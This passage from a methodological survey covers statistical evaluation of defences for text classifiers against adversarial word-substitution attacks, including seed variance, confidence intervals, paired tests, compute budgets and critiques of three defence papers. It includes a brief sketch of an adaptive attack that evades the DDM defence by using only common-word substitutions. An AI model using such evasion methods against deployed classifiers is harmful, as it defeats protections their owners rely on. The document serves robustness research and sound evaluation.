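| 2 | 17.8% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| 4 | 20.7% | 18.6% |

B is the better choice for someone who can run only one or two trials, and A for someone who can run more. A paper that reported only the best scores, 24% and 19%, would hide this. Dodge and colleagues found a real example in sentiment classification, where a simple logistic regression did better than a neural network when the budget was fewer than ten trials, and worse when it was larger. In another comparison, the best of three ways to represent words depended on whether the budget was two hours, a day or ten days.

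*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the formula tends to give values that are too low. In the example, the team's best result for A after four trials was 24%, but the formula gives 20.7% because it allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased alternative. But when *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three such estimators, the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. An unbiased estimate can vary more from one set of trials to another, which can matter more than a small bias when ranking two methods.

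These curves need little extra computation if the team has already measured every trial under attack, but the team must keep and publish the results of unsuccessful settings. The curves also depend on the range of settings searched. If the search had stopped at five small steps, no number of trials would have revealed FreeLB's gains. Papers should therefore publish the range for each defence, the number of trials and the rule for choosing the winner. For *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference against their own list of details to report, and none included everything on it.

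## Repeated runs and statistical uncertainty

Retraining the same defence with a new seed and attacking it on different texts would give a different score. Many papers report only one score for each defence, so readers can't tell whether a two-point gap comes from the defences or from chance.

### Where the variation comes from

The training seed fixes random choices such as the order of the training texts, so the same data and settings produce a different classifier with each seed. Some defences, such as RanMASK, and some attacks, such as GeneticAttack, also involve randomness, whereas TextFooler's search does not. Some texts are easier to attack than others, so the score also depends on which texts the evaluator uses.

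Wang and Lin argue for attacking the entire test set. This removes the randomness of drawing a subset, such as the 1,000 texts that Li and colleagues took from the 7,600 in the AG News test set. But a test set is itself a sample of the texts that a classifier might be given. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that correctly answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions. Because their answers involve no randomness, running them again would give the same scores, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

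| Source of variation | What reduces it | Does one run on the full test set remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a subset of the test set | attacking more of it | yes |
| The test set being a sample of possible texts | a larger test set | no |
| Training seed | training more models | no |
| Random choices in the defence or attack | repeating the attack | no |

Suppose an evaluator trains S models with different seeds and attacks them all on the same n texts. If the defence and attack make no random choices, the variance of the average score is

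σ_seed² / S + σ_text² / n + σ_mixed² / (S × n)

The first term covers seeds that produce a better or worse model overall, the second covers texts that are easy or hard for every model, and the third covers texts that fool some models but not others. The first term shrinks only with more seeds, and the second only with more texts. If seeds alone move a score by 2 points and the choice of texts alone by 1.5, one run has a typical error of 2.5 points. Five seeds reduce this to about 1.7, but adding more seeds cannot bring it below 1.5.

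Randomised ensembles can give different results on each run even when the trained model and the texts stay the same. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) notes that SAFER and RanMASK vary too much to use without combining predictions over many randomised copies of each text. If each copy is equally likely to get either of two labels, a label's share of 100 votes has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the predicted label can change between runs.

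### When the seed decides the result

Raina and colleagues' DDi-AT experiments show how large an effect the seed can have. They trained the defence with different numbers of search steps and attacked it with PWWS. These results are for the version that combines five harmful shifts per text, and each mean is followed by its standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average).

| Search steps | Before calibration | After calibration |
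|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.6% ± 21.2 | 28.1% ± 2.1 |
| 7 | 31.7% ± 3.0 | 29.9% ± 1.2 |

Raina and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used for this experiment, but they report three for several others. Three runs at 63%, 63% and 26%, for example, would produce the figures in the first row. With those results, a team that trained only one model could have reported either a strong defence or a weak one. The spread falls to about two points after calibration, so most of it probably came from differences in how much each model disrupted the attack's search.

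With three runs, the average has a standard error (its typical error) of 21.2 / √3, or 12.3 points. So few runs also give an unreliable estimate of the standard deviation, so a 95% confidence interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors, or 53 points, each way, which covers every possible accuracy. The five-step version's 19-point lead before calibration is therefore no evidence that it is more robust.

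Results vary more between seeds for some defences than for others. Under TextFooler, with DeBERTa on film-review sentences, the standard deviation was 0.5 points with no defence, 1.7 for FreeLB, 2.2 for ASCC and 4.6 for training at a temperature of 200. If each average comes from three seeds, the calibrated eight-point gain from high-temperature training with DeBERTa has a 95% interval from about −3 to 19 points. BERT's 4.9-point gain at a temperature of 10 has a narrower interval, from about 2 to 8, because its runs agreed more closely. DeBERTa's gains under the other three attacks are clearly above zero by the same calculation, so some improvement is likely, but its size under TextFooler is very uncertain.

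### Adversarial training over five seeds

Jin et al. and Morris et al. reached opposite conclusions about augmenting training data with attacked texts. In a preliminary experiment by Jin et al., augmentation raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 7.2 points on film-review sentences and by 4.3 points on SNLI. Jin et al. report one figure for each model and no measure of spread.

Morris and colleagues attacked 9,595 film-review sentences from the MR training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 successful examples, and their stricter attack, TFAdjusted, produced 825. They trained BERT on the original data alone and with each set of examples added, using five seeds for each version. They then ran both attacks on 1,000 test sentences. The added examples made no significant difference to robustness when averaged over the five seeds.

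They offer a simple explanation for the disagreement. Robustness varied considerably between seeds, and between epochs of the same training run, so Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each training set and seen an improvement by chance. The choice of test texts is a less likely cause. With 1,000 texts, a gain of 7.2 points is about 4.5 standard errors, far more than sampling texts usually produces. But that calculation treats the two trained models as fixed, so it can't rule out that the gain came from the choice of seed.

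Augmentation may still help despite Morris and colleagues' result, because five seeds can easily miss a gain of a few points when scores vary a lot. The effect may also depend on the model, since Formento, Feng and colleagues found that augmentation helped RoBERTa but not BERT. There is only weak evidence that it helps BERT on MR.

### Confidence intervals

If the evaluator treats the trained model as fixed, the uncertainty from the choice of texts is easy to calculate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends thinking of test questions as a random draw from a much larger population. For a score p on n independent texts, each either correct or incorrect, the 95% interval is approximately

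p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 45% accuracy under attack, the interval depends on the number of texts as follows.

| Texts attacked | Number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' samples | 1,000 | ± 3.1 points |
| Full MR test set | 1,066 | ± 3.0 points |
| Full SST2 test set | 1,821 | ± 2.3 points |
| Full AG News test set | 7,600 | ± 1.1 points |

Attacking the whole of MR is therefore hardly more precise than attacking a sample of 1,000 texts from a larger dataset.

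The formula works badly for scores near zero. If 2 of 100 texts survive an attack, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%. The Wilson interval, which adjusts for this, runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a software library that calculates the Wilson interval and the tests described below.

These intervals also assume that the texts are independent. When several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error up to three times as large. The same problem arises when an evaluator attacks five trained models on 1,000 texts and treats the results as 5,000 independent outcomes. The evaluator can instead resample whole texts, keeping all five outcomes for each text together, but this still leaves out the uncertainty from using only five seeds. *A Calibrated Instrument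 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Comparing two defences on the same texts

Two defences usually face the same test texts, and a text that is easy to attack under one is often easy under the other. A paired test takes advantage of this by ignoring texts on which the two have the same outcome. Let b be the number of texts that only defence A classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only defence B does. McNemar's test, in its simplest form, calculates

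z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that if the two models were equally robust, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. When b + c is below about 25, an exact version of the test is safer.

Pairing can make a comparison more sensitive. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The gap between them must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, and about 8 in a paired test. Averaging over repeated answers to each problem lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging doesn't help with an ordinary classifier, which gives the same answer every time, but it could help with RanMASK and SAFER.

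A paired test compares only two trained models. Wang applied such tests to pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering dataset, more pairs differed significantly than random variation in the questions would explain. A significant result there could mean only that one seed produced a better model than the other. To show that one defence is better than another, an evaluator has to train each several times.

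### A lead of 30 texts

Wang and Lin call training at a fixed temperature TTSO and their own version TTSO++. With BERT on SST2, TTSO++ scored 43.27% under TextFooler and TTSO scored 41.63%. On 1,821 texts, that is 788 correct against 758, a lead of 30 texts or 1.64 points. The unpaired standard error of the difference is

√(0.4327 × 0.5673 / 1,821 + 0.4163 × 0.5837 / 1,821) = 1.64 points

The lead is therefore one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to 4.9 points.

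A paired test might be more decisive. Its result would depend on how many texts had different outcomes under the two methods, but Wang and Lin don't report the outcome for each text.

| Texts with different outcomes | Only TTSO++ correct | Only TTSO correct | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 35 | 3.0 |
| 446 | 238 | 208 | 1.4 |
| 800 | 415 | 385 | 1.1 |

The lead is significant only if the outcomes differ on fewer than about 235 texts, or 13% of the test set. The middle row uses a rule of thumb from Wang, who found that the variance of the difference between two models is often close to p × (1 − p), the variance for one model alone. Wang's evidence comes from language models answering questions, so the rule is only a rough guide to classifiers under attack.

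The wider results are stronger evidence. TTSO++ beats TTSO under TextFooler in all 12 combinations of four datasets with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, by between 0.2 and 4.1 points. If the two methods were equivalent and Wang and Lin trained every model independently, TTSO++ would have an even chance of winning each comparison and a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning all 12. This holds even if comparisons share a test set, because equivalent methods would have an even chance on any fixed set of texts.

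Sharing test sets weakens the case that TTSO++ would also win on new texts. Three comparisons use each test set, so if one set happened to suit TTSO++, it could produce three wins at once. Counting each dataset once leaves four wins out of four, which would happen by chance 1 time in 16, and two of the four datasets consist of film-review sentences. TTSO++ also wins all 12 comparisons under TextBugger, but those presumably use the same trained models, so they add little evidence about how results vary across seeds.

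The wins also don't establish that the change in method caused the improvement. TTSO++ sets the temperature for each text to

T = 10 + 0.5 × H

where H is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty. With two classes, H is at most ln 2, or 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. All 12 comparisons involve two classes, and it is hard to see why such a small change would add as much as four points. Some unreported difference between the two sets of runs might have contributed. Several seeds for each method would give a spread for every comparison, and a run with a fixed temperature of 10.35 would show whether adjusting it for each text matters.

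### The best of many defences

The top-scoring defence in a large comparison probably owes part of its score to luck. Suppose eleven defences are equally robust and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be 3.2 points above the true value, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores will be 6.3 points. Rerunning the winning defence with new seeds and new texts gives an estimate without this bias.

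Testing every pair of defences requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Li and colleagues' eleven defences and undefended BERT form 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally robust, tests at the 5% level would still produce about three significant differences on average. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05 / m, the next below 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass.

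Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine language models (36 pairs) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correction, though each would have been significant in a single test at the 5% level. Chandrahas had only total scores and therefore used unpaired tests, so a paired analysis might have separated some of these models. Still, gaps of about one point were doubtful even with 14 times as many items as Li and colleagues attacked per dataset.

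The right correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. If a paper names its new defence in advance and claims that it beats all ten rivals, all ten tests have to succeed, so each can use the 5% level. If it claims that the defence beats some of them and picks out the significant results afterwards, it needs a correction for all ten. Chandrahas points out that the correction has to include every comparison the researchers made, including unreported ones. The same applies to versions of a defence that a team tried on the test set and dropped.

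### How many seeds are enough?

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference between two models, and a similar one works for seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the 5% level, each defence needs roughly

S = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2τ² / δ²

trained models, where τ is the standard deviation between seeds, assumed equal for both defences. The formula is slightly optimistic when S is small, because the evaluator also has to estimate τ from the same runs. The table allows for this.

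| Standard deviation between seeds | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 5 points | Gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 seeds | 3 seeds | 2 seeds |
| 2 points | 17 seeds | 4 seeds | 3 seeds |
| 5 points | 100 seeds | 17 seeds | 6 seeds |

Three seeds are therefore enough to confirm a ten-point gain from a stable defence, but far too few to confirm a two-point gain from an unstable one. Most of the spreads that Raina and colleagues report for TextFooler fall within the range of this table. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. The true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the observed one, so a small reported spread is weak evidence that a defence is stable.

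The number of texts also limits how small a difference a benchmark can detect. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions under favourable assumptions, including scores that vary smoothly between 0 and 1. Accuracy under attack is noisier because it counts each text as either right or wrong. If two defences have different outcomes on a quarter of the texts, detecting three points takes about 2,200 texts. At that rate of disagreement, the smallest gain detectable 80% of the time is 4.4 points with 1,000 texts and 3.3 points with SST2's 1,821, which is twice the lead of TTSO++ over TTSO.

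An evaluator can also check the whole procedure on a case where the right answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent here is to train one defence with two separate groups of seeds and compare the groups as if they were different defences. If the groups regularly differ by three points, a three-point lead over another defence is weak evidence that the leading defence is better.

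## Designing a comparison on a limited computing budget

Controlling for everything that can distort a comparison multiplies the work. Testing ten defences, counting the undefended model as one, on four datasets with five seeds requires training 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 models. If each of four attacks makes about 400 queries per text, running them on 1,000 texts takes about 1.6 million queries per model, or 320 million in all.

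### What the full grid costs

*Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long BERT takes to train on an A100, a common data-centre processor. One pass through the training data took 165 seconds on SST2, 552 on AG News, 561 on IMDB and 26 on MR. At four passes per model, training the 200 models would take about three days on one A100 if every defence trained as fast as plain BERT. Adversarial training takes several times as long.

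The attacks take more computing time. If a training step takes as long as three predictions, 320 million queries would take about eleven days based on the same timings, with more than two thirds of that time spent on IMDB's long reviews. This estimate leaves out the attacks' own checks, such as measuring sentence similarity.

Randomised ensembles can require far more computation than all of this, because they classify many copies of the text for each query. In Li and colleagues' benchmark on AG News, three attacks on 1,000 texts required about one million classifications from undefended BERT and 187 million from RanMASK. The three ensembles (RanMASK, SAFER and DNE) accounted for about 98% of all classifications in these attacks. If two of the ten defences in the planned grid classify 100 copies per query, the total rises from 320 million to 6.7 billion.

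Tuning requires additional training runs. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* describes a "light grid search" over three batch sizes and three learning rates. Trying all nine combinations for each of the ten defences on each of the four datasets would take 360 training runs, more than the comparison itself. An evaluator can reduce this number by tuning on one dataset and reusing the settings, but the best settings may differ between datasets, as the step counts for FreeLB++ did.

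### Screen with cheap attacks, finish with strong ones

A staged design tests every defence briefly, then spends most of the computing budget on the few that matter to the result. For example, the final round could include the undefended model, two well-tuned older defences and the two new defences that did best in the first round.

| Stage | Defences | Seeds | Attacks | Texts per dataset | Queries |
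|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1,000 | 320 million |
| Screen | 10 | 2 | 2 cheap | 300 | 19 million |
| Final round | 5 | 5 | 4 strong | 1,000 | 160 million |

The final round can reuse the models from the screening round, so the evaluator trains 140 models instead of 200. Tuning has to come before the screening round, or the evaluator may reject a good method because its settings were bad.

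Worst-case scoring reduces the number of queries further, because a text that one attack has broken needs no more attacks. Suppose 450 of 1,000 texts survive the first attack, 350 survive the second and 300 the third. The four attacks then process 2,100 texts instead of 4,000, which reduces the final round to about 84 million queries and the whole design to about a third of the full grid. The actual reduction is somewhat smaller, since the surviving texts tend to take more queries. The evaluator also loses the separate scores for the later attacks, and so cannot see whether the ranking depends on the attack.

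The main danger in a screen is using attacks that are too weak. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, a small neural network called WordCNN had an accuracy of 76.8% on unmodified texts. Its accuracy fell to 44.3% under A2T, a fast attack designed for use in training, to 27.6% under BAE, and to 5.8% under GAversary, an evolutionary attack. A screen that used only A2T would have made a very fragile model look moderately robust. GAversary changed 21% of the words, while the other two changed 13% to 14%, so heavier edits explain part of its larger effect.

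Query counts can also be a poor guide to how long an attack takes to run. GAversary sent six to eight times as many queries as A2T but finished sooner than either of the attacks it was compared with on WordCNN. It is worth timing each attack on a few dozen texts before choosing any for the screen.

Accuracy under a weak attack is still useful as an upper limit on the final score, because adding stronger attacks cannot raise worst-case accuracy. Suppose defence A scores 30% in the screen and defence B scores 50%, but strong attacks then reduce B to 25%. A might be the better defence, so the evaluator should test it against the strong attacks too. If B had scored 35% under those attacks, A could not have beaten it, apart from sampling error and differences between seeds. This reasoning assumes that the final score includes the screening attacks and that both rounds use the same limits on edits.

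*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) instead compares its new defence with four others under three attacks on two older kinds of network, and with eleven others on BERT under TextFooler alone. This gives many baselines for BERT, where readers are most likely to look, but the BERT ranking depends on one attack.

### Share the texts and spread the seeds unevenly

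Attacking the same original texts under every defence takes no extra computing and makes paired tests possible. If two defences both score about 45% but have different outcomes on a quarter of the texts, testing both on the same 1,000 texts measures the gap between them about as precisely as testing each on a separate set of 2,000. For ensembles, cutting the number of texts is safer than cutting the number of copies, because using fewer copies changes the defence itself. With 250 texts, the 95% interval around a score of 45% is about 6 percentage points either way.

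Attacking the undefended model once and testing every defence on the resulting texts would cut the number of attacks in the grid tenfold, but the attack would no longer search for each defence's weaknesses. In Raina and colleagues' transfer test, this method missed many of the errors that a calibrated direct attack found. Transferred texts are suitable for finding bugs or rejecting clearly ineffective defences, but not for the final ranking.

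Extra seeds reduce uncertainty most for the models whose scores vary most. Suppose an evaluator has ten training runs to divide between two of Raina and colleagues' models, the undefended one (with a spread of 0.5 points) and the high-temperature one (4.6 points). Training each model five times would give the difference between their mean scores a standard error of 2.1 points. Training the undefended model twice and the high-temperature model eight times would reduce it to 1.7.

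The evaluator must estimate how much each defence's results vary between seeds from a few early runs, which may agree by chance and make the variation look too small. A reasonable compromise is to train three models per defence, then add seeds for the most variable defences under a rule fixed in advance. Adding seeds only until a favoured defence scores better would make false findings more likely.

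### Shared code and leaderboards

Reusing earlier results would save even more computation, but only if they are comparable. Three code collections help with this. TextAttack supplies attacks, TextDefender contains the defences from Li and colleagues' benchmark, and AdvBench4Text is the code released by Wang and Lin.

Papers that use the same code can still report different results. Wang and Lin's benchmark and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* share two authors, and both draw on TextDefender and run TextAttack's default attacks on whole test sets. With BERT on SST2 under TextFooler, Flooding-X scored 11.6% in the benchmark and 4.1% in the later paper. The undefended scores were almost equal, at 6.6% and 6.3%, so Flooding-X appeared to help in the benchmark and hurt in the later paper. Publishing the exact settings, the trained models and the outcome for each text would let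 others find the cause.

RobustBench's fixed set of attacks keeps old and new scores for image defences comparable but becomes less informative as better attacks appear. A text leaderboard would also need to test randomised ensembles with a separate procedure and count classifications as well as queries.

AttackBench addresses a different problem by ranking the attacks. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe how it compares 102 gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers:

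1. A wrapper around each classifier counts every prediction and gradient calculation, and all attacks get the same budget.
2. The benchmark records the smallest successful change that each attack finds for each image, even if the attack later moves on to a worse one.
3. It plots accuracy against the size of the change allowed, then combines the best results of all the attacks into one curve.
4. An attack scores higher the closer its own curve lies to the combined one, and its final score is the average over all classifiers.

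The APGD attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another on the same set of photographs. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function.

Most of this procedure would work for text. An evaluator could run ten implementations of word-substitution attacks on one undefended classifier, using about four million queries, then use the best in the final round. The measure of perturbation size is harder to transfer, since changing two words can alter a text's meaning more than changing ten. The evaluator could plot accuracy against the share of words changed, but would need to check separately that the labels remain correct.

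AttackBench can also add a new attack without rerunning the old ones, because it stores their results. In the example grid, running a new attack on all 200 stored models would take about 80 million queries, and adding a new defence would take 32 million. Old scores may still fall when a better attack raises the standard, so each published ranking needs a date or version number.

### Three recent papers against the same list

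The table compares what three defence papers report. Defensive Dual Masking (DDM), by Yang and colleagues, hides suspicious words before classification. PuRE, from *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, removes the strongest shared direction from the vectors that represent a text's words. The third defence is Wang and Lin's TTSO++.

| | Yang and colleagues: DDM | Wang and Lin: TTSO++ | *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*: PuRE |
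|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | TextFooler, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug, TextBugger; SemAttack in an extra test | TextFooler, TextBugger | TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS |
| Datasets | 4, plus MNLI in an extra test | 6 | 8 |
| Texts attacked | 1,000 "successfully attacked" samples | whole evaluation sets | whole evaluation sets |
| Underlying models | BERT, RoBERTa; Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5 in an extra test | BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, BGE-M3 | BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, Qwen2.5, BGE, GIST |
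| Baseline tuning | most scores copied from the original papers; one method rerun with default settings | default settings for adversarial training; search over label-smoothing coefficients | default settings from the original papers |
| Seeds | 5 for DDM, with standard deviations | no number in the main text | no number in the main text |
| Adaptive test | none among the experiments | none in the main text | none in the main text |

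Yang and colleagues give the most information about seeds, but they copied baseline scores from the original papers, which undermines their comparison. Many of those papers lack results for some of the four attacks, so the averages cover different sets of attacks. The next table shows DDM's lead over the baseline with the highest published average, recalculated using only the attacks for which both have a score.

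| Dataset | Best baseline | Attacks in common | Published lead | Lead on common attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | MVP | 3 | 7.2 points | 6.5 points |
| AG News | LLMPM | 1 | 2.5 points | 1.0 point |
| IMDB | Adv-Purification | 2 | 1.4 points | −1.2 points |
| MR | MI4D | 4 | 12.1 points | 9.9 points |

On IMDB, DDM falls behind. On MR, the published lead is over RSMI, although MI4D had a higher average.

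Claims of statistical significance also need checking. On SST2 under TextFooler, DDM averaged 63.3% with a standard deviation of 0.9 over five seeds, and the best baseline scored 62.9%. The paper marks DDM's improvement over that baseline as significant at p < 0.001. However, the difference calculated from the published figures is only one standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.4, even if the baseline's score is treated as exact.

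A larger doubt is whether DDM faced as hard a test as its baselines. When Yang and colleagues compared three ways of finding suspicious words, all three faced the same total of about 3,510 altered words or word pieces under TextFooler on SST2. Separate attacks on each version would almost certainly have made different edits, so the team probably reused a fixed set of altered texts. But the AG News scores they copied for undefended BERT, FreeLB++ and RanMASK match those from Li and colleagues' direct attacks. If DDM's main results also come from a fixed set, it faced an easier test than these baselines.

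An adaptive test for DDM is easy to design. In the main experiments, DDM hides the 20% of words in a text that were rarest in the training data. An attacker who knows this could use only common words as replacements, so DDM would hide harmless words and leave the attacker's edits in place.

The PuRE experiments cover the most datasets and underlying models, but their nine baselines don't include TTSO or TTSO++. With BERT under TextFooler, PuRE scored 30.4% on SST2, 25.9% on MR and 17.2% on MRPC, whereas Wang and Lin had reported 43.3%, 38.1% and 42.5% for TTSO++. Much of TTSO++'s lead may come from disrupting the attack, which is a reason to calibrate both models and compare them directly.

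PuRE may disrupt attacks too, because it uses random numbers to estimate the direction it removes. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.5% on SST2 and 3.9% on MRPC, where undefended BERT scored 2.3%. The paper suggests that unpredictability makes effective attacks harder to construct. Randomness may also have helped training, since clean accuracy on MRPC was 82.2% with it and 75.8% without it.

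To separate these effects, an evaluator could fix the random numbers while the attack searches, then test the altered texts on the original model. A run on 1,000 texts would take about 400,000 queries, roughly 0.1% of the number needed for the full grid.
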